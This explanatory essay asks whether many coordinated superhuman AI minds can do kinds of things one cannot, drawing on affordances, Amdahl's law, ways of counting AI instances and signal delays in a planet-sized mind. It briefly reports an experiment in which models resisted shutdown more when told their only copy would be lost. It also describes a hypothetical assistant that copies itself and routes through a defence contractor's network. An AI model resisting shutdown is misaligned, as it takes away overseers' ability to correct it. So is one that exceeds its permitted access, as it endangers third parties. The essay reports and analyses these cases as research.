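# Whether a group of superhuman minds could do different kinds of things from one such mind

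## What the question asks

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of intelligence far above that of any human. Researchers studying catastrophic AI risk have often pictured it as a single agent. But AI systems are software, and anyone with enough hardware can run many copies of one. Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI risk, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, have described scenarios with millions of AI copies working at once. It is an open question whether a coordinated group of superintelligent minds could do kinds of things that one such mind could not, or only the same things more often and sooner.

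A superhuman mind here means one that outperforms the best individual human in nearly every cognitive domain. A group means several such minds that exchange information and work towards a common goal. No one has yet studied such a mind across all domains, so arguments about groups of them start from people, present AI systems or theory, and depend on how much of that evidence or reasoning applies to superhuman minds.

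Designing and producing a new medicine, for example, requires choosing a biological target, finding a molecule that acts on it, working out how to make the molecule, testing it in animals and people, satisfying a regulator and running a factory. Suppose one superhuman mind does all the intellectual work. A second could check its reasoning, or plan the synthesis while the first studies side effects. A thousand could divide up a long list of candidate molecules, but it is harder to say what the millionth would do.

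Suppose the list holds a million candidates, each candidate takes one mind an hour of thought, and the chosen molecule needs a trial that follows patients for two years. If the minds can divide the list perfectly and lose no time coordinating, the totals are as follows.

| Number of minds | Time to go through the list | Time including the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 114 years | 116 years |
| 2 | 57 years | 59 years |
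| 1,000 | 42 days | 2 years and 42 days |
| 1,000,000 | 1 hour | 2 years and 1 hour |

Adding a second mind saves 57 years, but the 999,000 minds added after the thousandth save less than six weeks in total, because more minds can't shorten the trial. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, lists this among the fundamental limits on any superintelligence, because experiments that can't be simulated precisely enough, including many on living organisms, have to run in real time.

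The table shows a group doing one thing sooner. Whether it also shows a group doing something one mind cannot depends on what "can do" means, how capable the one mind is, what equipment each side has, and what counts as a new kind of thing.

### Affordances

The perceptual psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill (*The Theory of Affordances*, 1979). A surface that is horizontal, flat, extended and rigid affords support, but only relative to the animal. A pond supports a water bug but not a horse. Similarly, a person can grasp a five-inch cube in one hand but not a ten-inch one. The width is a physical property of the cube alone, but whether the cube can be grasped also depends on the hand.

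What a person can do also depends on social arrangements. In Gibson's example, a postbox lets someone mail a letter if they can write one and live in a community with a postal system. Without the postal system, they would be just as skilled at writing letters but could no longer mail them.

AI auditing has borrowed the word for a related purpose. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, written at the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, define a system's available affordances as the resources and opportunities in its environment that let it influence the world. Internet access is the standard example. They then distinguish three sets of capabilities:

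- Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances.
- Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has.
- Reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus whatever the system could do after obtaining further affordances from where it stands.

A trained chatbot whose files are in cold storage has the absolute capability to hold a conversation but cannot currently hold one. A language model that fails at adding six-digit numbers but can browse the web can find an online calculator, so six-digit addition is a reachable capability for it but not a contextual one. Sharkey and colleagues treat ability and affordances as independent dimensions. More affordances enlarge the sets of contextual and reachable capabilities but leave the absolute capabilities unchanged.

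The same is true of the medicine. A superhuman mind without a laboratory can describe a molecule. With a laboratory it can make a few grams, and with money and a contract manufacturer it can supply a country. Its ability is the same in all three cases, so what it can do also depends on the resources it has.

The use of these terms has not settled. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) follows Sharkey and colleagues and adds that a system's capabilities have an absolute ceiling, and that its affordances partly determine how close it gets to that ceiling. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which proposes a governance framework for AI agents, instead classes a system's components and design as affordances and reserves "capabilities" for the actions the system can carry out with its tools, such as executing code. From here on, an affordance is something an agent can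 do given its abilities, situation and means. This is closest to a contextual capability in the auditing vocabulary, and it keeps Gibson's point that affordances depend on both the agent and its surroundings.

On this definition, adding a mind can change affordances in more than one way. Gibson held that an animal's richest affordances come from other animals, and a person's from other people, because they respond to what one does. A second superhuman mind therefore adds something new to the first one's surroundings. Extra minds may also provide more places to act from. Sharkey and colleagues count the extent of a system's distribution among its affordances, meaning how many people it interacts with and how deeply it is built into other systems. A thousand instances (running processes of an AI model, each with its own context and memory) in a thousand hospitals can recruit patients that one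 instance in one office cannot. The number of minds explains this difference only if one mind with a thousand data lines to the same hospitals could not do as well.

### How high the bar stands

Definitions of superintelligence differ by several orders of magnitude in how much intelligence they require. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) adds three markers. The "human baseline" is the intellectual capability of a representative adult with the information and technical aids of a developed country. The "civilization baseline" is the combined intellectual capability of all humanity at the time of writing. "Strong superintelligence" is vastly above the civilization baseline.

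Genewein and colleagues require an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem, with the technology and cultural artefacts of 2010. It should also be at least ten times faster. If "tens of thousands" means 30,000, the experts do 300,000 years of work in total, and the ASI has to do better within a year. It must do this across virtually all tasks and domains of human activity, so a program that is superhuman only at Go or at predicting protein structures does not qualify.

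Depending on the bar, "one superintelligence" can mean something weaker than an existing organisation or something stronger than a whole research field. In the medicine example, a mind slightly better than the best chemist, physician and process engineer in their own fields might still do worse than a drug company, simply because the company has thousands of people working at the same time. A mind that meets the DeepMind bar outperforms the company by definition, at least in the parts of the work that consist of thinking.

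Under the DeepMind definition, a single ASI may consist of millions of instances that interact with the world in parallel. Genewein and colleagues say that they set the bar high to avoid the complications of telling individuals from collectives. That is reasonable for their purpose, which is to chart routes from human-level AI to something far beyond it. But a result about "an ASI" in their sense is not necessarily a result about one mind as opposed to a group, since the ASI may itself be a group. The definition also compares an ASI with humans and not with other ASIs, so the fact that an ASI outperforms 30,000 people does not show that a second ASI would add nothing.

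They also consider a stricter "human obsolescence" test, but set it aside for the rest of their report. Under this test, a system counts as ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of humans. The test can easily be adapted to the present question by asking whether a superhuman mind performs any better with a thousand peers than without them, and on which tasks.

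The definition of a superhuman mind given at the start uses the lowest of these bars, the best individual human. The question is most substantive under this definition, because the definition does not settle how such a mind compares with a large organisation.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's book also sorts superintelligence by how it exceeds human thought, in a chapter that Katja Grace summarises in the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of smaller intellects that interact. It does best on tasks that can be split up and done in parallel, and adding members or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans do things that other animals cannot.

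Companies show that a group can have high collective intelligence without matching speed or quality of thought. The introductory site AISafety.info describes corporations as strong examples of collective intelligence, though they fall short of collective superintelligence, a term Bostrom reserves for systems much more powerful than present human groups. A corporation can design every part of a smartphone, but however many people it hires, it is too slow to write an operating system in one minute. The site also says that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, because it took a quality of thinking that Einstein had and they lacked. This is a thought experiment with no data behind it, and it assumes that each member of the group is less able than the individual. In a group of superhuman minds, every member already has that quality, so the open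 question is what working as a group adds.

In the medicine case, a speed superintelligence would do a design team's decade of thinking in days, then wait two years for the trial. A collective superintelligence would divide the list of candidate molecules among its members. A quality superintelligence might understand the disease well enough to identify the right molecule without a list.

Each form of superintelligence is good at different tasks, which Bostrom calls its direct reach. He argues that all three forms have the same indirect reach, because any of them could in time create the other two and so carry out their tasks as well. A speed superintelligence could use its extra time to invent a better kind of mind, and a sufficiently able collective could divide up the same research among its members.

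Indirect reach resembles the auditing framework's reachable capabilities in that both include what an agent can do after first acquiring something it lacks. In the auditing framework, the agent acquires resources and opportunities, whereas in Bostrom's account it builds a different intelligence. Both notions become uninformative when the agent's time and means are unlimited. Genewein and colleagues met the same difficulty in defining ASI: humans could in theory match an ASI at any task by first building an ASI to do it. The restriction to ten years and the technology of 2010 is meant to rule this out. A claim that one mind and a group "can ultimately do the same things" is often about indirect reach. It can be true even if the two differ greatly in what they can do within any period that people care about. For example, a speed superintelligence that must first invent a new kind of mind will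 not have the medicine in three years if the invention takes four.

### Two comparisons

Suppose a thousand superhuman minds each run on one rack of computers. The member comparison is between this group and one of its members on its single rack. The equal-resources comparison is between the group and one mind that has all thousand racks, plus whatever laboratories, money and network connections the group has.

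The member comparison favors the group, because a group can always let one member work while the rest stay idle. The set of things one member can do, A(1), is therefore contained in the set a group of n can do, A(n), provided that the other members do not get in the way and the task does not require a single agent. The equal-resources comparison has no such guarantee. The single mind might use its thousand racks to run faster, search more possibilities, or run as a much larger and better model. Which side comes out ahead depends on the task and on how much the extra hardware improves the mind's thinking.

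Because software is easy to copy, people can easily overlook the difference between adding minds and adding hardware. Bostrom observes that one can quickly make arbitrarily many exact copies of a digital mind "to fill the available hardware base". Making the copies takes almost no resources, but running a thousand of them at full speed takes a thousand times the hardware of running one. Someone who imagines "the same AI, but a thousand of it" has usually assumed the extra hardware without noticing.

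Many disagreements about groups come from mixing up the two comparisons. In a DeepMind report, Genewein and colleagues expect that groups of AI agents could solve problems beyond the cognitive capacities of any single agent among them, as a research institute takes on questions that defeat any single polymath. Grace suggests that anything a collective intelligence can do, a comparable speed-based one can do at least as well, since the fast mind doesn't have to split the task or communicate between the parts. These claims could both be true, because the institute outperforms a polymath of ordinary speed, while Grace's fast mind has been sped up to match the collective. They would conflict only if the DeepMind report claimed that the institute also outperforms a polymath who thinks a thousand times faster and has the institute's budget.

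In the medicine example, a thousand minds finish the list in 42 days, while one member would need 114 years. One mind running a thousand times faster would also need 42 days, so the group has no advantage over it. The right comparison depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to permit a second copy of a system needs to compare the group with one member, because in practice the second copy comes with its own hardware. Equal resources are needed when the question is whether being many is itself a source of power.

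### Three senses of "different in kind"

#### Computable in principle

Under the most permissive standard, a task counts as possible if some machine could do it with unlimited time and memory. By this standard, a group of minds cannot compute anything that one mind cannot. A simple argument for this uses the Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows a fixed list of elementary instructions and never runs out of memory.

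If a Turing machine could reproduce the thinking of each mind in a group, then a single machine can compute anything the group can. For example, suppose a thousand minds each think for T steps and send one another messages. A single machine can store all their states, advance each mind by one step in turn, deliver any messages, and repeat. After about 1,000 × T steps, plus some bookkeeping, it reaches the same answer as the group. The same method works for any number of minds and any T.

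The argument depends on minds being computable. Genewein and colleagues call it a widely accepted conjecture that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process with finite resources. They note one dissenter, Roger Penrose, who has proposed that consciousness may involve physics that no computer can simulate. If he were right, the argument might fail for some minds, but digital minds would still be computable.

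A more serious problem is that if the argument shows that groups of superhuman minds are nothing new, it shows the same about single superhuman minds. A patient person with a pencil, a rule book and endless paper can carry out the steps of a Turing machine without understanding them, and so can compute whatever a superintelligence can. For the medicine, the argument shows that one mind would get through the list of candidates, 114 years later. It doesn't apply to the trial or the factory, because a Turing machine turns symbols into other symbols and a medicine is a physical substance.

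#### Feasible within a deadline and a budget

A stricter standard also specifies the result, the deadline and the means. Suppose the medicine is due in three years. The trial takes two, which leaves 8,760 hours for the list. A group of 114 minds needs about 8,772 hours and misses the deadline by half a day, while a group of 115 meets it. Under these limits the 115th mind adds an affordance in the full sense, because the smaller group cannot produce the medicine within three years. The next 885 minds add none. Changing the deadline changes the threshold, and no number of minds is enough if the deadline is less than two years away.

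This sense of "different in kind" suits a question about risk because the people who would have to respond to a dangerous project work to deadlines too. It also makes every claim about groups depend on the stated limits. With equal resources, one mind running 115 times faster might supply what the 115th mind adds to a group.

Adding minds helps much less when the work grows steeply with the size of the problem. If each atom added to a molecule doubled the number of designs to examine, a thousand minds searching by brute force could handle molecules only about ten atoms larger than one mind could in the same time, because doubling ten times multiplies the work by 1,024. A million minds could handle molecules about twenty atoms larger. Genewein and colleagues make the general point that adding computing power helps little with NP-hard problems, for which no known method avoids such growth in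 the worst case. In practice, progress on these problems comes mostly from good approximations and rules of thumb, so one mind that finds a better rule may achieve more than a million minds that lack it.

Some authors would not count a difference of this sort as a difference in kind. Shanahan (2012), writing in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, reserves the term "AI+" for an intelligence that is significantly more cognitively sophisticated than a human's and that could not be produced simply by making human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous. By that definition, greater numbers alone cannot produce a difference in kind. Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would amount to the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. Shanahan's criterion concerns the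 kind of thinking involved, while theirs concerns what the whole group can achieve. Affordances depend on what the group can achieve, so Shanahan's criterion applies to a related but different question.

#### Requiring more than one party

Some actions require a second party, whatever an agent's speed or computing power. Gibson gives the example of trade, in which buyer and seller each offer something the other could not have alone. Even with unlimited intelligence, a lone agent cannot sell anything to itself, sign a contract with itself, or provide an independent check on its own work.

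The medicine needs several such actions: a regulator approves the developer's application, patients consent, and a hospital buys the medicine. But in each case the other party can be a human or a human institution, and one superhuman mind can deal with all of them. So a task that needs two parties does not necessarily need two superhuman minds.

A second superhuman mind would be necessary only if the other role also required superhuman ability. Suppose the case for the medicine's safety rested on an analysis too intricate for any human to follow, and the regulator insisted on an independent review. One superhuman mind could not obtain approval, however fast it ran, but two might if they were independent of each other in the sense the regulator cares about. A second instance of the same model, with the same training and blind spots, may not qualify. Whether it does depends on when several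 instances count as one entity.

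## When AI instances count as one entity and when as a group

A regulator who wants an independent review of a new medicine has to decide whether two instances of a model count as two reviewers or one. Courts may soon face a similar question. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection. The copies consult other companies' models, and an agent approves a route through a defence contractor's network. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist. The assistant and its copies might count as one agent, because they started out identical, or as eighteen, because each had its own task and memory.

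The answer depends on what makes something one entity, and the candidate tests disagree. Four ways of organising the work on the medicine show where:

- A thousand copies of one model each examine their own share of the candidate molecules, with separate contexts.
- One model plans the project and delegates pieces of it to sub-agents, which report back.
- A firm consists of agents that different developers trained, such as a chemist, a trial designer and a lawyer.
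- A single mind runs on computers all over the planet.

### Weights, processes and memory

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine its responses. If we count by weights, the thousand copies are one entity and the firm's agents are several. The planner and its sub-agents are one entity only if they all run the same model, and they may not, since small models are cheaper for simple jobs. The planet-wide mind is one entity, assuming it has a single set of weights.

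As *Where is the Mind?* (2026) recounts, the philosopher David Chalmers denies that the model is the individual in a conversation, partly because a model does not change as the conversation develops. If one copy of a model has spent a month on liver damage and another on factory design, they know different things and would give different advice. A regulator concerned about shared blind spots still has a reason to look at the weights.

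Counting running processes gives a thousand for the copies, but it isn't obvious what a single process is. Providers may send successive turns of one conversation to different servers, and a single chip may work on many conversations at once. Counting by hardware would therefore split one conversation among several entities and assign unrelated conversations to the same entity. Chalmers also considers the virtual instance, which is one model's handling of a conversation, whatever machines it runs on. On that view, a user who switches models halfway through has talked to two entities. Chalmers himself proposes counting threads. A thread is a chain of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before, so the user who switches models has talked to only one entity. The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all of these candidates.

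Shared memory comes in degrees. A commenter on *AGIs as collectives* (2020), an essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, ranks pairs of AI processes by how much they have in common. Pairs that match bit for bit come first, then pairs in which one is a later state of the other, then pairs that share an earlier memory. Lower pairs have the same network but no common memory, and the lowest have networks with different architectures. Two copies that branch off after a month of joint work both remember that month and diverge from then on. Sub-agents that receive only a brief and return only a result share a small part of the planner's memory. The firm's agents may share all their files, but so do the employees of an ordinary company, and nobody counts them as one person.

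### Goals

Arbel and colleagues count AI agents by their goals, because they want the law to be able to deter the agents from doing harm. They give the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her, so the law has to treat the twins as two agents. If each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly take the punishment, or hand her property to Betty before a court can seize it. The law then has to punish both, as though they were a single agent.

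By this test, the thousand copies are one agent if each wants only that someone find the molecule. They are a thousand agents if each has what philosophers call an indexical goal, such as being the one that finds it. A climber who wants to reach the top of Kilimanjaro, for example, is not satisfied when a friend gets there. Copies with identical training could have either kind of goal. The firm, which looked like several entities when judged by weights, can be one agent by this test if all its members care only about the firm's success.

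Goals are also hard to observe. Two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same goal, and researchers can't yet read goals off a model's weights. Arbel and colleagues propose letting the boundaries between AI entities form by themselves. The law would recognise companies that humans own and AI agents run, each with its own money and computing power. The agents in charge would have reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals, and companies that chose badly would run out of resources. The surviving companies should act coherently enough for courts to treat each as a unit. This prediction rests on economic reasoning, without data from real companies of this kind.

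Asking a model what it takes itself to be does not settle whether its instances are one entity or a group either. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) mentions six coherent framings of an AI self: the weights, the instance, the collective, the lineage, the character and the larger system around the model. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes a direct test. Experimenters tell a model about another deployment with the same parameters, context, objective and preferences, and ask the model whether that deployment is itself. The model should say yes if it identifies with its parameters and no if it identifies with its own instance. Its answer shows how it conceives of itself, but not whether that conception is correct.

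In an experiment by Palisade Research, which Arbel and colleagues cite, models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the prompt stated that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again. Some models may therefore treat the survival of a copy as partly their own survival. But the added words also drew attention to survival in general, which may have increased resistance by itself.

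### Bandwidth and severed links

The more information the parts of a system exchange, the more it resembles one mind. Ngo points out that human language carries far less information than human thought, whereas AI agents could send each other data at whatever rate their designers allow. The thousand copies exchange nothing while they work, the parts of the planet-wide mind exchange a great deal, and the firm and the planner with its sub-agents lie in between. No particular rate marks the point where a group becomes one mind, and engineers could change the rate from day to day.

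The commenter on Ngo's essay suggests a sharper test, in which two sets of computers count as two AIs if both would keep pursuing goals after every cable between them was cut. The thousand copies would carry on as before, as would the firm's agents if each is generally capable. Sub-agents might finish their assignments and stop. Cutting the planet-wide mind in half would produce two planners if each half can make plans, but a half that only stores memories would do nothing.

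However, this test shows what the parts could do alone, which may differ from what they do while connected. A flatworm cut in two can grow into two worms, but it was one worm before the cut. Likewise, a planet-wide mind that could survive being split in two may still be one mind before the split.

| Test | Thousand copies | Planner with sub-agents | Firm of different agents | Planet-wide mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
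| Same weights | One | One, if all run the same model | Several | One |
| Same running process | A thousand | Several | Several | One |
| Shared memory | A thousand | Partly one | Partly one | One, apart from delays |
| Shared goals | One or a thousand, depending on the goals | One, if the sub-agents adopt the planner's goals | One, if all aim at the firm's success | One |
| Bandwidth | A thousand | In between | In between | One |
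| Severed links | A thousand | Depends on the sub-agents | Several, if each is general | Depends on the design |

### Modules, services and collectives

Ngo distinguishes three arrangements. A single AI may consist of modules that its developers train together on one objective. In Eric Drexler's 2019 "Comprehensive AI Services" model, interlinked AIs each perform their own kind of task. A collective consists of many individual AIs that work together much as people do.

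In a collective, training shapes each member as an individual, and cooperation emerges because it suits the members. Unlike a module or a service, each member is generally intelligent and can play several roles. Members are also fairly similar to one another, and each may have large-scale goals of its own.

The planet-wide mind fits the description of modules, and the thousand copies would form a collective once they communicated. The firm fits neither description, because its agents are general, like the members of a collective, but differ in their training, like services. The planner's sub-agents are members of a collective if they are full copies of the planner, and closer to services if they are small specialised models.

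The distinction matters to Ngo partly because a collective can redesign how its members work together, whereas the modules of a single AI fit together more rigidly. He expects this rigidity to make the modules more efficient, and supports the point with an argument about brain size. He also thinks a collective is likely to be less goal-directed than a single AI because its members may pursue different goals, although competition between them could make it more goal-directed. Throughout, he compares a collective with a single AI that can do the same amount of intellectual work. This suits his question about safety, but it rules out by assumption any difference in how much intellectual work the two can do.

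The commenter doubts that there is a real division between one AI and several. Some systems are clearly one or clearly many, but many others may be a mixture, just as some icy bodies are borderline planets. One example is iterated distillation and amplification, a proposed training method. A network learns to imitate a person who can call on copies of the network's previous version, and the process repeats. The result is a single network, but if every imitation were perfect, it would do what an enormous number of people consulting one another would do.

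The objection also affects forecasts. Genewein and colleagues list large multi-agent collectives as one of four paths to superintelligence, along with scaling, new AI paradigms and recursive improvement. But a collective with dense enough links may be hard to distinguish from a single scaled-up model. Such borderline cases don't make every case unclear, just as the dispute over Pluto doesn't cast doubt on whether Earth is a planet.

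### When a group acts as an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that a group can be an agent if, as a whole, it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it and a capacity to process both, according to the summary in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026). In this view, the group's members need not share beliefs or desires.

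Suppose three agents in the firm vote on whether the medicine works and whether it is safe, and the rules require release if both answers are yes. One agent accepts both claims, another accepts only that it works, and the last accepts only that it is safe. Each claim wins by two votes to one, so the firm officially accepts both and releases the medicine, even though two of its three members think it fails one of the conditions.

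Jørgensen and colleagues replace the question of what a group believes with one about prediction. A group is a collective agent if treating it as one rational, goal-directed agent correctly predicts what it does. To make this exact, they describe the system with two causal models. In the detailed model M every member is a separate agent, and in the simple model M* a single agent takes their place. A mapping τ translates outcomes in M into outcomes in M*, and a mapping ω translates interventions, such as a tax that changes what members want. The simple model is valid if, for every intervention y that ω covers,

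τ(outcomes of M after y) = outcomes of M* after ω(y).

Changing something among the members and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and letting the single agent respond. Where chance plays a part, the probabilities must match. The single agent must also choose the best action for some goal in every circumstance, and its behaviour must vary with the circumstances. Otherwise anything would qualify, because every action is optimal for a goal that values all outcomes equally.

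An example from the paper, adapted here to the medicine, shows that shared goals are not enough to make two instances count as one entity. Each instance chooses an old or a new manufacturing method for its half of the production. The shared payoff is 2 if both choose the new method, 1 if both choose the old one and 0 if they differ. Each makes the best choice given what the other does. Both choosing the new method is stable, but so is both choosing the old one, because an instance that switched alone would lower the payoff from 1 to 0. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick the new method for both halves. The two-agent model therefore allows an outcome that the one-agent model excludes, and the pair fails the test.

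Arbel and colleagues would count this pair as one agent, since both instances want exactly the same thing. The pair would also pass the causal test if each instance assumed, when choosing, that the other would adapt to its choice, because both would then pick the new method. So how the members reason about one another matters as well as their goals.

A group can also have a goal that none of its parts has. In an actor-critic system, a common design in machine learning, a critic predicts the reward of each action and an actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward. The critic's objective is accuracy and the actor's is a high prediction, so neither aims at the reward itself. Jørgensen and colleagues prove for a simple one-step case that the pair behaves like a single agent that maximises the reward.

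They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, where each country decides how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. Compared with always predicting the original levels, this method's error was 95% lower when each country chose the level with the greatest total benefit to its citizens, 89% lower under median voting, and 9% higher when a randomly chosen citizen decided. So the same people can be more or less like a single agent depending on how they make decisions. The 95% result is close to true by construction, because the model of a country has the same form as the sum of its citizens' preferences. The 9% increase may partly reflect how hard it is to predict a random draw.

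### A mind the size of a planet

The planet-wide mind counts as one entity on most of the tests because its description assumes that its parts work closely together. The speed of light limits how closely they can do so. Light takes about 42 milliseconds to travel the Earth's diameter of 12,742 kilometres. For a mind running a million times faster than a human, that is nearly 12 subjective hours, so a question and its answer would take almost a day. Optical fibre around the surface would be slower, at about 28 subjective hours each way, because the route is about 20,000 kilometres long and light travels through glass at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum.

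Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, studies the physical limits on "Jupiter brains", computing systems the size of a planet or larger. He measures delay by the ratio

S = length / (signal speed × time per processing step),

which is the number of steps one part completes while a signal crosses the system. A human brain is about 0.1 metres long, with signals at 100 metres per second and steps of a millisecond, so S is about 1. For an Earth-sized mind with steps a million times shorter and signals at the speed of light, S is about 42 million. To bring it back to 1, the mind would have to be 30 centimetres across.

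However, a mind does not need to act as a whole at every step. The human mind takes hundreds of milliseconds to do so, and Sandberg calculates that a humanlike mind running at normal speed could extend over about 30,000 kilometres before delays began to slow it. Dividing this limit by a mind's speed-up gives the maximum sizes below.

| Speed relative to a human | Subjective time for light to cross the Earth | Largest size before delays slow the mind |
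|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 seconds | 30,000 km |
| 10 | 0.4 seconds | 3,000 km |
| 1,000 | 42 seconds | 30 km |
| 1,000,000 | Nearly 12 hours | 30 m |

An Earth-sized mind could therefore work as a unit at about twice human speed, while one running at a million times human speed has to fit inside a building. The diameter is the worst case, but the average distance is not much better. Sandberg's later note *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* gives the average distance between two random points in a sphere as 36/35 of its radius. For an Earth-sized mind, that means a signal delay of about 22 milliseconds, or six subjective hours at a million times human speed.

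*Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* argues that a mind cannot be "of one mind" if much of it is unaware of the current situation. Sandberg suggests that organising the mind in layers could solve this problem. In the brain, fast low-level systems handle most perception and behaviour, and slower high-level systems step in when needed. People experience themselves as single minds despite the resulting delays, and even after losing the main connection between the brain's two halves. He conjectures that a mind with more layers could be much larger and still be unified at the top.

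Layers help most with decisions that can wait. Suppose a fire breaks out in a factory in Brazil. At a million times human speed, the part of the mind there could think for nearly 12 subjective hours before news of the fire reached the far side of the planet, and for almost a day before any advice came back. It would have to decide alone, and if it could do that well, it would pass the severed-links test as an agent in its own right. Parts that run the same model could predict one another's reactions to facts they all know, but not to news that hasn't reached them yet.

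A very fast mind spread across the planet would have to work much like a group. This limits the equal-resources comparison between a group and one mind with the same hardware. A thousand racks in one building might run as one very fast mind. The same racks on five continents could run as one mind only if it thought slowly or left most decisions to its parts.

### If unity comes in degrees

For many systems, the question "one or several?" may have no definite answer. It is still possible to ask whether groups can do different kinds of things, but the question has to be more precise. The equal-resources comparison doesn't require counting minds. Researchers can hold the hardware fixed and study what changes when the parts have separate contexts, different training, slower links or the power to decide alone. Designers can vary each of these separately, and each may add some affordances and remove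 others. The member comparison does require a member, but any unit that can work alone will do, such as one copy on one rack.

The count matters more for tasks that require two parties, because it can determine whether the task is possible. The right test depends on why the task needs a second party. A regulator who fears shared blind spots would look at training and might reject a second copy of the same model as a reviewer. A hospital that needs a backup in case its network fails would look at whether each copy can work alone, and could count the same two copies as two parties.

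## Whether one fast mind can do everything a group can

A thousand superhuman minds would need 42 days to go through the list of candidate molecules, and so would one mind running a thousand times faster. In *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace gives a general argument for expecting the fast mind to keep up. With a group of n minds on one side and a single mind running n times faster on the other, it goes:

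1. A group saves time only on work that its members can divide and do in parallel.
2. Its members generally spend more on communication than the parts of one fast mind do.
3. A group cannot finish a single unit of work as soon as the fast mind can.
4. Therefore the fast mind can do anything the group can, at least as well.

Grace calls the group and the single mind "comparable" without defining the word. The natural reading is that the single mind runs n times as fast as each of the group's n members, because both sides then do the same amount of thinking per hour.

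The first three steps list drawbacks of being many. They support the conclusion only if the fast mind can also reproduce whatever the group does. For thinking, it can do this with a simple schedule. Suppose a thousand members each work on one part of a problem. Every second, the fast mind spends one millisecond on each part, which at its speed equals a full second of ordinary thought. Each part therefore advances as far as it would have in the group, and the fast mind can carry results between parts as the members would. The Turing machine that advanced each mind in turn took a thousand times longer than the group, but the fast mind finishes when the group does. If some parts turn out to be short, it finishes earlier, because it moves on to the remaining parts while the group members who have finished sit idle.

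Grace's example is finding a fact on the internet. Someone running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching at once would gain much less, and how much they gained would depend on how widely their search times varied. Ten copies that searched in the same way would be no faster than one. If each person's time is equally likely to fall anywhere between 5 and 15 minutes, then on average one person takes 10 minutes, the quickest of ten takes about 5.9, and one person at tenfold speed takes 1.

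### Work that has to happen in order

The gap between the group and the single fast mind is widest when some of the work is serial. Suppose that planning the medicine's manufacture would take one member of the group 1,000 hours, with 900 spent on separate questions about suppliers, equipment and purity, and 100 on a chain of decisions that each depend on the one before. A thousand members can answer the separate questions in 0.9 hours, but the chain still takes 100. The group therefore needs 100.9 hours, which makes it about 9.9 times faster than one member. A single mind running a thousand times faster than a member needs one hour.

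This is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for computers with several processors. Let one worker's time on the whole job be 1, and let s be the share of it that is serial. With n workers, the serial part still takes s and the rest takes (1 − s)/n, so

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/s. If 10% of the work is serial, the speed-up cannot exceed 10, however many workers there are.

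| Members in the group | Speed-up with 10% serial work | Speed-up with 1% serial work | Speed-up from one mind running that many times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 91.0 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | Just under 10 | Just under 100 | 1,000,000 |

If the manufacturing plan is due in four days, no group of these minds can deliver it, because the chain alone takes longer than that. One mind running eleven times faster can deliver it in 91 hours, so speed makes something possible here that adding more minds cannot. AISafety.info gives the example that no number of people working together will ever play great chess at one second a move.

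*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026), which models how much human effort AI agents need, describes Amdahl's law as ultimately just algebra on the definition of a serial fraction. The hard part is finding out how large the fraction is. One practical measure is the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) applies it to a main AI agent that has several sub-agents research parts of a question at once. If the main agent takes 10 steps and three sub-agents take 20, 30 and 40, the system takes 100 steps in total but the critical path has 50, so working in parallel at best doubles the speed.

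The law also assumes a job of fixed size, and large groups often take on larger jobs. Liang cites Gustafson's law as the counterpoint, since extra workers can handle more problems in the same time instead of one problem sooner. Suppose a thousand minds spend one hour on a chain of decisions and nine hours on separate work. One mind at the same speed would need 9,001 hours for the same project, so the group is about 900 times faster. But the mind running a thousand times faster would still finish slightly sooner, in about nine hours instead of ten.

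A group can finish some chains of steps sooner by preparing for every result in advance. If each step has two possible outcomes, one member can do the first step while two others do the second, one for each outcome, and four more do the third. Ten steps then take only as long as one, but they need 1,023 members, and twenty steps need more than a million. Extra members can therefore substitute for speed, but the group roughly doubles with each added step, and the method is impractical when a step has thousands of possible outcomes.

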